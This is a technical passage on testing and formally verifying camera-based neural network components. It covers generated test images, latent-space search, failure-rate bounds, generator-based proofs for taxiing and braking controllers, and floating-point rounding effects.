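A precondition that combines several conditions is rarely met, even if each condition is common. If one frame in ten shows a vehicle close ahead, one in twenty shows a low sun, and the two are independent, about one in 200 shows both. For their requirements on digits and portraits, Mozumder and colleagues chose pairs of features that seldom occur together, for example in fewer than 1% of images. Some of these requirements had fewer than 300 real examples. Recordings also contain many similar frames. A car that follows a lorry for 20 seconds at 30 frames a second records 600 images of essentially one scene. The most dangerous scenes are especially rare because drivers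 try to avoid them.

### Three sources of new images

A team can alter photographs, render scenes in a simulator, or use a trained generator.

| Source | Control | Realism | Correct answer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed photographs | Limited to changes such as blur, brightness and rotation | High for small changes | Same as for the original, if the change preserves it | Collecting and labelling the originals |
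| Simulator | Exact, for every setting the simulator offers | Limited by its models of objects, light and camera | Follows from the settings | Building the scenes |
| Trained generator | Approximate, through text or latent variables | Often photographic | Uncertain | Training, computing time and inspection |

Transformed photographs are the easiest test images to produce, but transformations such as blurring cannot add a car to an empty road. An image generator can add one, but may place it 12 metres away instead of the specified 8. Some teams use a generator to make a simulator's images look more realistic. The simulator's settings still limit which scenes they can produce.

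### Searching a simulator for failures

Scenic is a programming language for describing random scenes. A Scenic program for the driving rule could place a vehicle 4 to 10 metres ahead in the same lane and draw its type, its colour and the height of the sun at random. The toolkit VerifAI can use such a program to search for violations of a requirement, a process known as falsification:

1. Draw a scene from the program, render the image and run the component on it.
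2. Compute the margin by which the output meets the postcondition. For the driving rule, this is the acceleration with its sign reversed, so braking at 2 m/s² gives a margin of 2.
3. If the margin is negative, record the scene as a failure.
4. Choose the next scene, either at random or close to the scenes with the smallest margins so far.

Suppose the component accelerates only if the vehicle is white (one in ten), the gap is between 9 and 10 metres (one in six) and the sun is very low (one in twenty). Only one scene in 1,200 causes a failure, so there is a 43% chance that 1,000 random scenes include no failure. A guided search may find one sooner if the margin shrinks gradually as the sun sinks, but it has no advantage over random sampling if the margin doesn't shrink before the failure.

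Each failure comes with the settings that produced it, so an engineer can change one setting at a time to find the cause. But the search covers only what the program and the simulator can represent. Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SeFaR* that failures in operation often come from unexpected variations in weather, lighting or terrain, which a simulator's designers may not have included.

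### Generating tests from a requirement

RBT4DNN, the method of Mozumder and colleagues, starts from a requirement in the if-then-shall form and generates images that should meet its precondition. The generator is Flux, a text-to-image diffusion model with 12 billion parameters. Prompting Flux with the precondition was not enough. Some of the resulting driving scenes had cars coming the wrong way or a camera at the wrong height. The method therefore adapts the generator first:

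1. Label every training image with glossary terms, using a scene graph, a measuring program or a visual question-answering model.
2. Select the images whose terms meet the precondition, and caption each one with the text of the precondition.
3. Fine-tune the generator on these pairs. The original weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only a small set of added weights, a technique called low-rank adaptation.
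4. Prompt the adapted generator with the precondition and different random noise to get as many images as needed.
5. Run the component on each image, and report a failure if its output breaks the postcondition.

The postcondition serves as the oracle, so nobody has to label the generated images individually. This works only if the images meet the precondition. Each requirement has its own adapted generator, because generators trained on several requirements at once met the preconditions less often. Fine-tuning on one data-centre graphics processor took 52 to 83 minutes on average, depending on the data set.

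Mozumder and colleagues tested 23 requirements, with 1,000 images per requirement in each of ten runs:

| Images | Requirements | Example | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 6 | A very thick 3 must get the label 3 | About 97% or more for five requirements, under 90% for very thick 7s |
| Portraits (CelebA-HQ) | 6 | A person with glasses and a hat must get the label "eyeglasses" | Under 90% for two requirements with human labels, for four with model labels |
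| Driving scenes | 7 | With a vehicle within 10 metres ahead in the same lane, do not accelerate | 100% for two requirements, 99.7% for two, under 90% for three |
| Animals (ImageNet) | 4 | An animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs must get the label of some bird | 93.7% to 99.5% across three classifiers |

To measure consistency, Mozumder and colleagues used their single-term classifiers to check whether the generated images met the preconditions. Across the 19 requirements on digits, portraits and driving, an average of 91.9% did. Driving scenes had the lowest average, 82.3%, with a minimum of 65%. Some of the mismatches are classifier errors. In the 65% case, the car should be in the leftmost lane, and all but one of the images they inspected clearly showed it there.

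They measured realism with the kernel inception distance, which compares the features that a standard network extracts from two sets of images. Fine-tuning reduced the distance to the training images by about three quarters for digits and driving scenes, but by only 26% for portraits with human labels, probably because Flux had already learned from many faces. The driving images come from a single town in the CARLA simulator, so "realistic" for those images means similar to CARLA's graphics.

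The diversity measure compares how often each glossary term occurs in the generated images and in the training images that meet the precondition. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical frequencies, was at most 0.048 for the driving scenes, compared with 0.07 to 0.30 for Flux without fine-tuning. The generated images therefore have much the same mix of features as the training data, so a feature missing from the training data will probably be missing from the tests too. The measure also ignores anything outside the glossary.

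In some images that all three ImageNet classifiers failed, a moth sat on a large flower and the classifiers named the flower. The developers have to decide whether that is a fault. One classifier also mistook six-legged insects for ticks, which is a clear error.

Several authors inspected 30 failing images from each of the ten cases with pass rates under 90%. They judged all 300 realistic, and in most cases a large majority met the precondition. The exception was the rule that the car must accelerate at a green light if no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead. All 30 failing images inspected for this rule showed a vehicle within that distance, so not accelerating was correct.

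Mozumder and colleagues report false positive rates below 11.5% throughout, but these are percentages of all tests rather than of failures. For the green-light rule, false positives made up 11.3% of tests and accounted for all of the estimated failures. After they retrained this generator without images of a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead, only one of 1,000 new tests failed, again on an image that broke the precondition. The new tests probably contain few scenes with a vehicle 20 metres ahead, although the rule covers them.

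*SeFaR* extends the approach by changing features that should not matter. It starts with images on which the component meets the requirement and uses a diffusion model to alter one feature, such as the colour of the vehicle ahead. A question-answering model searches the failing images for shared features, which the next round explores in more detail. In the driving scenes, blue, green and teal vehicles consistently led to failures, and trucks were the most common vehicle type among them. For a network that detects big rocks in images from Mars rovers, dust storms caused failures. Engineers can act on these findings more easily than on a list of failing images, for instance by collecting more photographs of blue vehicles.

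### Searching and covering the latent space

Sampling at random finds common failures but can miss rare ones. A trained generator computes each image from a list of numbers called latent variables, and a small change to them can alter the pose, colour or style of the whole object. A program can therefore search for failures among a few hundred or thousand latent variables instead of all the pixels. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, use a genetic algorithm:

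1. Start from latent variables whose image the classifier labels correctly, and make 25 copies with small random changes.
2. Generate the 25 images. For each, subtract the highest score of any wrong class from the score of the expected class.
3. If a difference is negative, the classifier has made a mistake, so return that image.
4. Otherwise keep the ten copies with the smallest differences. Replace the rest with new combinations of these ten, again with random changes. Double the size of the changes if the smallest difference did not improve, and reset it if it did.
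5. Limit every latent variable to the range observed in training, and repeat from step 2 up to 250 times.

With the larger of two initial step sizes, the search produced a misclassification from at least 97% of the starting images in every task. The search time depends on the generator. On the same graphics card, a diffusion model took about 1.9 seconds to generate an ImageNet-sized image, while a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained against a second network that learns to detect generated images, took 0.02 seconds. A search that uses all 250 rounds generates 6,250 images, which would take 3.4 hours with the diffusion model and about two minutes with the GAN. However, the GAN took 15 days to train, while fine-tuning an existing diffusion model for one class took half an hour.

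*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) avoids the long search by attaching a small trainable network to a diffusion model and adjusting that network separately for each test until the component fails. The paper reports 20% to 100% more relevant failures than earlier generators in a comparable time. The adjustment takes a lot of memory because it has to account for every denoising step.

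When a search finds no failures, it may still be unclear which parts of the latent space it tried. Combinatorial coverage addresses this by dividing the range of each latent variable into intervals and requiring the tests to include every combination of intervals for any two, or any three, variables. With ten variables and five intervals each, there are 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, complete combinations, but only 45 × 25 = 1,125 combinations for pairs of variables. Each test covers 45 of these, so a few dozen tests can cover them all. Covering all 15,000 combinations for three variables takes at least 125 tests. The tool CIT4DNN applies this idea to image generators. Full coverage does not guarantee that the tests include, for example, a white van at dusk, because a latent variable may not correspond to anything a person would name.

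Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, explore the surroundings of each starting image in many directions. Their tool LATTE encodes the image as latent variables z and picks an "anchor" z′, the encoding of an image from another class. It then moves three tenths of the way towards the anchor:

z + 0.3 (z′ − z)

LATTE replaces the result with the nearest entries in a learned codebook, which helps keep the image plausible, and then decodes them. The procedure is fast because it takes only one step per test. The table shows the average number of failures, which are images that the classifier classifies differently from the starting image.

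| Classifier | LATTE | Mimicry | SINVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4, handwritten digits | 2,982 | 2,451 | 322 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 5,513 | 4,287 | 684 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 6,284 | 5,429 | 815 |

These counts are hard to convert into failure rates. Duan and colleagues describe the budget both as 10,000 tests for each of 100 starting images and as 10,000 tests in total, so the first count could mean 0.3% or 30%. A changed answer may also be correct, because an 8 that moves towards a 9 may end up looking like a 9, and nobody checked the images by eye. Duan and colleagues measured the distance from the starting image with a separate vision network, and LATTE's images stayed closer than those of the other tools, but a small distance does not show that an image still belongs to its original class. Encoding and decoding can also change the answer by themselves, which a team can check by encoding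 the starting image and decoding it without changing the encoding.

The second experiment was a search for images on which two classifiers disagree. If such an image has a single correct label, at least one classifier must be wrong. For clothing images, LATTE found 4,726 disagreements in 10,000 tests, compared with 2,696 for CIT4DNN. The two classifiers have test accuracies of 93.45% and 92.37%, so they can disagree on at most 14.2% of the ordinary test images. LATTE's rate of 47% is much higher, which shows that it concentrates on difficult or ambiguous images. This makes it useful for finding faults but unsuitable for estimating how often they occur.

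### Failures from invalid images

The main objection to all these methods is that a reported failure may come from a bad image rather than a fault in the network. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, tested this with five generators and 220 human assessors. They counted an image as valid if a person could confidently give it one of the task's labels. They also asked whether the image still had its expected label, because if the test expects a 7 but the image shows a clear 1, a network that answers "1" is correct.

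For handwritten digits, 96% of the images were valid on average. For photographed house numbers, 81% were valid, but only 38% of these kept their expected label. SINVAD did particularly badly on the house numbers. The assessors agreed on whether 74 of its 100 reported failures were valid. They judged 67 of those valid, but only about six of the 67 (9%) still showed the expected digit. DLFuzz, which makes small pixel changes, kept the label in 99% of its valid handwritten digits, but such changes cover very little of the input space.

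Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic validators, which reject images that an autoencoder reproduces badly but do not check the labels. The validators agreed with people in 78% of cases. They wrongly rejected legible black-and-white house numbers because the training images were in colour, and they accepted ImageNet pictures that people saw as meaningless patchworks.

Maryam and colleagues repeated the human check with newer generators and 364 assessors. For their search with the larger step size, the table shows how many of the misclassified images the assessors confirmed as valid and correctly labelled. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is an autoencoder that can also generate new images.

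| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| Teddy bears (ImageNet) | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| Pizza (ImageNet) | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

In total, people confirmed 363 of 1,104 reported failures, or 33%. The diffusion model did best on CIFAR-10 and pizza but worst on digits. A search for misclassifications tends to produce invalid tests because turning a 4 into something close to a 9 is an easy way to change the classifier's prediction. RBT4DNN avoids this because it samples images without regard to the component's output.

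Latent regularisation can make the images more plausible. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, study truncation, which moves the latent variables w towards their average w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ (w − w̄)

Setting ψ = 1 leaves the latent variables unchanged, while ψ = 0.6 moves each one 40% of the way to its average. Truncating at 0.6 raised the share of failing images that people accepted from 44% to 80% for handwritten digits and from 52% to 68% for CIFAR-10. Each setting had only 25 cases, so the 95% confidence intervals for the digits are wide, at 24% to 65% without truncation and 59% to 93% with it. The images also became more alike, with the average perceptual difference between digits falling from 0.194 to 0.152. Truncation therefore removes some of the unusual images that a tester may be looking for.

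An adaptive version reduces ψ only as far as each starting image requires. For digits, it produced 15 accepted failures from 161 starting images, while a fixed ψ of 0.6 produced 20 from 455. The adaptive version saves computing time, but a smaller share of its failures was valid (60%).

### Calculating a failure rate

Suppose a team generates 1,000 random images for the driving rule. The component fails on 40 of them, and 50 are invalid because they break the precondition. The failure rate on the 950 valid images depends on how many of the 40 failures are on invalid images. It is 0 if all of them are, and 40 / 950, or 4.2%, if none are.

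The team can estimate the failure rate on valid images by inspecting only the 40 failures, because it already knows that 50 images are invalid in total. If 30 of the failures are valid images, the rate is 30 / 950, or 3.2%. Even if the 50 were only a classifier's estimate and the true number were as low as 10, the rate would still be 3.0%. Sampling error matters more, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.1% to 4.5%.

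If no test fails, the team can still derive an upper limit. A component that fails on a share p of the images passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, n has to satisfy

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2

The team therefore needs 2,995 tests without a failure for a limit of 0.1%, 299 for 1%, and 29,956 for 0.01%. Every test image has to meet the precondition. If only 82.3% of the generated images do, as in the driving scenes of Mozumder and colleagues, the team needs about 3,640 images for the 0.1% limit. It also has to fix the number of tests in advance. If one test fails, continuing until 2,995 in a row have passed would not justify the claim. After repairing the network, the team needs new images to test it again.

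Two of the driving requirements had no failures in 10,000 tests. Even if only 65% of these images met the precondition, the failure rate is below 0.05% with 95% confidence. But this bound applies only to images from a generator trained on one simulated town. If 2% of real scenes show an unlit lorry at night and the component fails on all of them, the real failure rate is at least 2%. If the generator never produces such a scene, these failures won't show up however many tests are run.

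In theory, a team can allow for the difference between the real and generated distributions. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of images. The real failure rate is then at most the generator's rate plus d. However, *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) reports that a neural network can easily tell real images from generated ones, even with the latest generators. If a network can do this with 95% accuracy on an equal mix of real and generated images, d is at least 0.9. The upper limit on the real failure rate is then at least 90%, which is too high to be useful.

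### Whether failures recur on real images

The same 2026 study provides the most direct evidence on whether test results transfer from generated images to real ones. It used a vision-language model to caption 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears, then gave the captions to several image generators as prompts. Within each generator, a network's error on generated images was strongly correlated with its error on real ones. For the generator Qwen Image, error on generated images accounted for up to 92% of the variation in real error. Tests on generated images can therefore help a team choose between networks. But the study also found that a network can do badly on real images without doing badly on generated ones. The correlation is also for overall error, so it does not show that a particular failure, such as the one with blue cars, would recur on the road.

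Generated images can also make a component look worse than it is. *What's in Common?* (2025) found that multimodal models generally did worse on synthetic than on real images when asked which objects two scenes share. The synthetic scenes included unusual backgrounds and proportions, such as a rubber duck as large as a remote control. Some of the additional errors may therefore be poor evidence of how the models perform on ordinary scenes.

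According to *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (2022), failures on generated images often recur in other networks. About 78% recurred in a second network with the same architecture, and 39% to 61% recurred in networks trained on a much larger set of images. The failures that recurred are therefore not due to a quirk of one network, but they may be due to a flaw in the generated images that affects all the networks.

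A team can use real photographs to test a weakness that generated images suggest. If the generated images suggest that the component accelerates towards blue cars, the team can photograph a blue car and a grey one separately, each parked 8 metres ahead of the camera in the same places and light, and run the component on the photographs. If it failed on 12 of 200 independent scenes with the blue car and 2 of 200 with the grey one, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and the team would have evidence that the fault occurs on real images. If it failed equally rarely with both cars, the original failures would more likely be due to the generated images than to the colour of the car, at least in the places and light that the team tried.

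## Proofs that use an image generator in place of the camera

Testing with generated images covers only the images tested. But a trained generator is itself a neural network, so a verifier can analyse it together with the perception component and prove a property for every image the generator can produce from a given range of inputs.

### The property and its premise

The generator G turns a true state s and a few latent variables z into an image. For the braking car, s is the distance to the vehicle ahead, and z stands for everything else that changes the picture, such as the light and the vehicle's colour. The image goes into the perception component f, so the two networks form a single network f(G(s, z)). With four latent variables, the combined network has 5 inputs instead of 691,200.

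The joined network also receives the true state, which a proof of a perception contract requires. If S is the set of states, Z the range of the latent variables and M the contract, the verifier can try to prove

for all s in S and all z in Z: f(G(s, z)) is in M(s)

This property concerns generated images only. To conclude that the component conforms on real images, a team also needs a premise:

for every s in S and every image x that the camera can record in state s: x = G(s, z) for some z in Z

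The generator must produce each image for the same state in which the camera can record it. If the camera can record a certain image when the gap is 8 metres, but the generator produces that image only for a gap of 12 metres, the proof does not cover the real case.

Generators can produce impossible images and omit real ones. An impossible image may cause the proof to fail even if the component handles every real image correctly, but it cannot make a successful proof wrong. An omitted image is more dangerous because the proof does not cover it, so the component may fail on it in operation even after the proof succeeds.

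### The taxiing study

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) applied this construction to an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. The task is the same as TaxiNet's, but the perception network is much smaller. It takes a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels and estimates the distance p from the centre line in metres and the heading error θ in degrees. The controller then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ degrees.

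They built the generator in three steps:

1. Record 10,000 images in a flight simulator, at random positions up to 11 metres from the centre line and random headings up to 30 degrees. All of them come from one 200-metre stretch of one runway. Shrink each image to 8 by 16 pixels.
2. Train a conditional GAN, whose generator receives the state as well as two latent variables between −1 and 1. The latent variables should capture the aircraft's position along the runway, which determines where the dashes of the centre line appear.
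3. Train a smaller generator, with four hidden layers of 256 ReLU units, to reproduce the first generator's images. Most verifiers can handle this simpler type of network.

When Katz and colleagues instead trained the small generator directly as a GAN, it seemed to produce only views from between two dashes. A proof using that generator would not have covered images that show a dash.

The verification works as follows:

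1. Divide the states into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres wide and half a degree high.
2. For each cell, find the smallest and largest steering angle over all its states and all latent values, using bound propagation and splitting the ranges of the four inputs.
3. From these limits, compute the range of positions and headings at the next step. Every cell that overlaps this range is a possible successor.
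4. To find the safe starting cells, mark all cells beyond the edge of the runway, then repeatedly mark every cell that has a marked successor. From an unmarked cell, the aircraft cannot leave the runway.
5. To find out where the aircraft ends up, begin with the starting cells and repeatedly replace the current set with its successors until the set stops changing.

The aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position across its width if the initial heading error is reasonably small. The analysis was inconclusive for cells near the edge where the aircraft points outwards, probably because it has too little room to turn. If the aircraft starts within 10 metres and 10 degrees of the centre line, it reaches a small region around the line within 16 seconds and remains there.

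These results hold for runs of any length and for any change in the latent variables from one image to the next, unlike a conformance rate for single frames. However, they don't cover other weather or other times of day, which Katz and colleagues left to future work.

### Composing and unrolling time steps

The cell method overestimates where the aircraft can go. Suppose a cell covers positions from 2.0 to 2.2 metres and headings from 5.0 to 5.5 degrees, and the estimates are perfect. The steering angle φ then lies between −4.05 and −3.68 degrees. The controller updates once a second. At this aircraft's speed and wheelbase, the heading changes by tan φ radians in that time.

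Step 3 combines the smallest heading with the strongest steering to get a lower bound of 0.95 degrees, and the largest heading with the weakest steering to get an upper bound of 1.81 degrees. Neither combination can occur, because the steering depends on the heading. The true range is 1.17 to 1.59 degrees, about half as wide. Rounding to whole cells adds to the error, because the next step has to start from every cell the range touches. If cells are half a degree high and start at zero, the overestimated range touches three cells and the true range touches two.

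Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, reduce both errors using composition and unrolling. Composition analyses the dynamics together with the joined network, so that each steering angle stays linked to the states that cause it. Unrolling combines several control steps into one large network and rounds to cells only at the end. They used exact star sets for the taxiing aircraft because α,β-CROWN returned infinite bounds for the tangent.

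| Method | Cells still reachable after convergence | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues' method | 661 | – |
| Composition, one step | 383 | 51 hours |
| Composition, two steps unrolled | 240 | 3,955 hours |

The original method's set is 175% larger than the set from two unrolled steps. Using the smaller set can make a proof possible. With cells twice as wide and twice as high, only the two-step method could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. But unrolling the second step took 77 times as much computing time as a single step, partly because each additional step adds two latent variables.

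### Emergency braking

Cai and colleagues also verified a car that brakes for a stationary vehicle. The state consists of a distance up to 60 metres and a speed up to 30 m/s, and they divided the state space into 10,000 cells. One version uses convolutional networks and grey images of 32 by 32 pixels, and the other uses networks with attention layers and colour images of the same size.

At 20 control steps per second, the single-step method could not prove any cell safe, even those where the car was almost stationary and 60 metres away. A car at 0.3 m/s moves 1.5 centimetres per step, which may take it just across the border of its cell. The method then treats the car as if it could be anywhere in the next cell, which is 60 centimetres long. In the analysis, the car can therefore cross a whole cell at every step and cover the 60 metres in about five seconds, although at 0.3 m/s it would need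 200.

The method proved 384 cells safe with two unrolled steps and 2,669 with three. Simulations found failures from another 3,463 cells, which left 39% undecided. Slowing the controller to 10 steps per second reduced the undecided share to 7.4%, and slowing it to 5 reduced the share to 3.5%. The slower controllers were easier to verify because the car moves further between roundings, but they were slightly less safe in simulation, so a team should not slow down a controller just to reduce the undecided share.

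The proofs allow very little visual variation. Cai and colleagues restricted each of the four latent variables to ±0.01, but they describe the generator as drawing these variables from a standard normal distribution, which would put all four in that range about once in 250 million draws. At each distance, the result therefore covers only scenes that look almost identical, not the variety of vehicles and lighting that the generator can produce.

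### Continuous time

Real controllers often run much faster than once a second. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, measured how the control rate affects the proofs for the taxiing aircraft. With a fixed-rate analysis, they verified 90% of the cells at one step per second, 76% at ten and none at 100. A faster controller normally steers better, so this decline comes from rounding that accumulates in the analysis.

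Their alternative method treats the steering as continuous. For each cell, it fits a linear formula that predicts the steering angle from the state, and adds an allowance for the difference between the formula and the network. A standard tool for differential equations then computes the aircraft's motion. The method verified 84% of the cells.

The figure holds only if the allowances are large enough, which a neural network verifier has to confirm. α,β-CROWN and nnenum could neither confirm nor refute this for about 80% of the cells, even though α,β-CROWN had up to 12 hours per query. A few of the remaining cells had counterexamples that exceeded the allowance by about 5%. Widening all allowances by 10% reduced the verified share only slightly, to 83%, but that figure also assumes, without confirmation, that the allowances are large enough.

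### Learned changes to a recorded image

Instead of creating an image from a state, a generator can alter a recorded one. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark of this kind for handwritten digits. The generator receives an image x₀ and latent variables that represent a distribution shift. In the benchmark, the shift is a shear, which slants the digit. The property is

for all z with ‖z − z₀‖ ≤ r: f(G(x₀, z)) is the correct digit

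Another network computes the centre z₀, which represents the average shift. The correct answer comes from the recorded image, so the generator doesn't need to produce the right state, but it must not turn one digit into another.

Shear has an exact formula, so a team could verify a network's robustness to it without a learned image generator. The formula also makes shear a useful test of the method, because a team can compute the correctly sheared images and measure how much the generated ones differ from them. Rain and glare have no such formula, so a team would need pairs of photographs of the same scene with and without the effect.

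### Latent regions for driving controllers

Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, derive the range of the latent variables from data. They train a variational autoencoder that compresses each simulated road image from 5,120 pixels to eight latent variables. They group the images by steering command, such as left or right, and enclose each group's latent values in a convex region with a small margin. They then join the decoder to the steering network and check that every point in the "left" region leads to a left turn. Each region is interpretable in that it corresponds to a named steering action, although the individual latent variables have no names.

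For unaltered images, two steering networks met all five requirements, and α,β-CROWN needed less than a second for each. Direct verification over pixel ranges took roughly ten times as long for two of the requirements. With brightness varying from 80% to 120%, the smaller network failed one requirement. The larger one met all five until the variation reached 50% to 150%, when it failed two. Each level of variation had its own autoencoder, so a new failure may also come from a change in the generator. In the published tables, "SAT" means that a requirement holds, whereas in the competition a satisfiable query means a violation.

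The formal definition sorts images by the output of the network under test. If the network steers left in a right-hand bend, the image goes into the "left" region and the wrong command counts as correct. The proof then shows that the network responds consistently to similar images, but not that it follows the road. Sorting by the commands of the simulator's autopilot, which Parameshwaran and Wang also recorded, would remove this flaw.

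### Exact camera geometry

For simple scenes, a formula can replace the trained generator. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a runway edge 15 metres to the side appears 15 pixels from the centre of the image when it is 1,000 metres ahead, and 30 pixels from the centre at 500 metres. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) use this kind of geometry in *NNLander-VeriF*, a framework for aircraft that land by camera. They write the camera model as a neural network with weights set by hand and join it to the controller. An ordinary verifier can then check how the aircraft's position affects its control commands.

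This generator does not need training data, and a team can check it by measuring where the runway edges appear in real photographs. Its images lack everything outside the formula, such as tyre marks, shadows or a second aircraft. Cai and colleagues consider geometric models unsuitable for complex scenes. Such models suit painted lines on a flat surface much better than traffic.

### Results on the competition benchmarks

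Three benchmarks in the 2026 verification competition use joined networks:

| Benchmark | What the query asks | Inputs that vary | Instances | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cGAN | Does the distance read from a generated image match the requested distance? | 5 | 21 | 17 minutes |
| LinearizeNN | Does the taxiing network stay within the allowance around a linear formula? | 4 | 60 | 15 minutes |
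| Distribution shift | Does a digit keep its label under all learned shears in the set? | 8 | 72 | 5 minutes |

Ladner and colleagues count only 3 regular-track instances that α,β-CROWN left unsolved outside the nine vision benchmarks discussed earlier, so it solved at least 150 of these 153. For LinearizeNN, 80% of queries remained open in 2024, so this is a great improvement unless the 60 queries in the benchmark are easier than most. An instance also counts as solved when the verifier finds a counterexample, which in LinearizeNN means that the allowance for that cell was too small.

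The cGAN benchmark has the largest networks, with up to 68 million parameters and images of up to 64 by 64 pixels. Each query restricts the distance and the latent variables to small ranges. The network that estimates the distance is the discriminator trained with the generator, so a proof shows that the two networks agree with each other, but not that the generator's images match a camera's or that the discriminator estimates distance correctly from camera images.

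### Estimating what the generator covers

Katz and colleagues measured coverage by computing, for each training image, the Euclidean distance to the nearest image that the generator can produce for the same state. A verifier finds this minimum reliably, whereas an ordinary search might miss it. A distance of 1 corresponds to one pixel changing from black to white. The small generator trained to copy the larger one had clearly shorter distances than the generator that missed the dashes. Its largest distance came from an edge line at a slightly wrong angle.

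Training images are a lenient test of an image generator, because it could memorise them and still fail to produce the images in between. Images it was not trained on are a better test. If 2,995 of these, drawn at random from one source, all lie within a distance r of a generated image for the same state, then with 95% confidence at most 0.1% of images from that source lie further than r from every generated image for their state.

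Euclidean distance can also understate the differences that matter most. Suppose a generator omits a distant pedestrian who covers 3 by 8 pixels of a windscreen image and differs from the road by 0.3 in each colour channel. The distance between the real and the generated image is about 2.5. An invisible change of one grey level in all 691,200 values gives a larger distance, 3.26. Besides measuring distances, a team should therefore look at the nearest generated images and check that they contain every object relevant to safety.

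A real image that lies near a generated one is still outside the proof. To include it, the verifier has to prove the property with a pixel margin:

for all s in S, all z in Z and all x with ‖x − G(s, z)‖₂ ≤ r: f(x) is in M(s)

The margin makes every pixel an input again, which the generator was meant to avoid, so the taxiing network would have 132 inputs instead of 4. Katz and colleagues suggested combining the generator with pixel noise in future work. A radius of 1 allows all 128 pixels to change by 22 grey levels, and it also allows a white spot where no real runway has one. Even a large margin would not include a real image with a broad shadow across the runway.

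Another option is to compare outputs instead of pixels. Parameshwaran and Wang assume that the steering command for a real image differs only slightly from the command for its reconstruction, and aim for a difference of about 1%. In the braking example, suppose the verifier proves that the estimate is at most 28 metres for every image decoded from a region, and reconstruction changes the estimate by at most 2 metres. The estimate is then at most 30 metres for any real image that the encoder places in that region. The team can test the 2-metre limit on fresh images but cannot prove it for all images, and must repeat the test whenever the perception network changes.

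Widening the range of the latent variables adds images, but only with variations that the generator learned from its training data. It may also add impossible images. Katz and colleagues narrowed their range from ±1 to ±0.8, removing 36% of the latent square, because images near the limits often contained artefacts. They reported little loss in coverage, but they made the cut after analysing their first verification results, which risks removing genuine failures along with the artefacts. A team can avoid this risk by finding the latent values that best reproduce its fresh images and fixing a range that contains them before running the verifier.

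A larger generator could omit fewer images, but the proof must also cover its layers. More units give the verifier more cases to split, and looser bounds on the pixels lead to looser bounds on the estimate. In the braking study, the single-step analysis took 125 hours of computing time with the convolutional networks and 2,631 hours with the attention networks. Flux, the generator used in the requirement-based tests described earlier, has about 175 times as many parameters as the largest network in the cGAN benchmark. At present, a team therefore has to choose between a realistic generator for testing and a small one for proofs.

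### When the proof adds something to testing

A proof is most valuable when failures occupy a tiny part of the generator's input range. Suppose a component fails only when each of five inputs lies within a particular 2% of its range. A million random tests would have about a 0.3% chance of finding a failure, whereas a completed proof rules such failures out. A proof can also cover every sequence of images in a closed loop, including those the team never simulates.

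The advantage of a proof shrinks if the generator covers real images poorly. If 1% of real images lie outside the generated set, reducing the failure rate inside the set from one in a million to zero hardly changes the overall risk. More photographs, or tests with a larger generator, would then be a better use of the team's time.

A team that only wants a failure rate for one version of the component may not need a proof, even if coverage is good. It could run the component on the 2,995 fresh images used to measure coverage. If all the estimates conformed, this would support the same limit of 0.1% without a generator. Combining coverage with a proof that has a pixel margin is more useful when the perception network is retrained. The measured coverage does not depend on that network, so the team can reuse it and only has to repeat the proof, whereas repeating the direct test after a repair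 would require new images.

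## Checking that a proof holds for the deployed software

Most verifiers analyse a network as a formula over exact real numbers. The deployed software uses floating-point numbers, which store a fixed number of binary digits, so it rounds the result of almost every operation. A proof about the formula holds for the software only if rounding cannot push an output across the limit in the requirement.

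### Rounding and the order of addition

Rounding makes a sum depend on its order. Double-precision numbers have 53 significant binary digits, so just above 2⁵³ they can represent only even whole numbers. If the computer rounds down, 2⁵³ + 1 becomes 2⁵³, and therefore

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1

A network layer adds up hundreds or thousands of products. The order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and the number of images processed at once. On parallel hardware, it can also change from one run to the next.

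Rounding can also break a property that is obvious from the formula. In exact arithmetic, the activation function x / (|x| + 1) never decreases as x grows. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that in single precision, which has 24 significant bits, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

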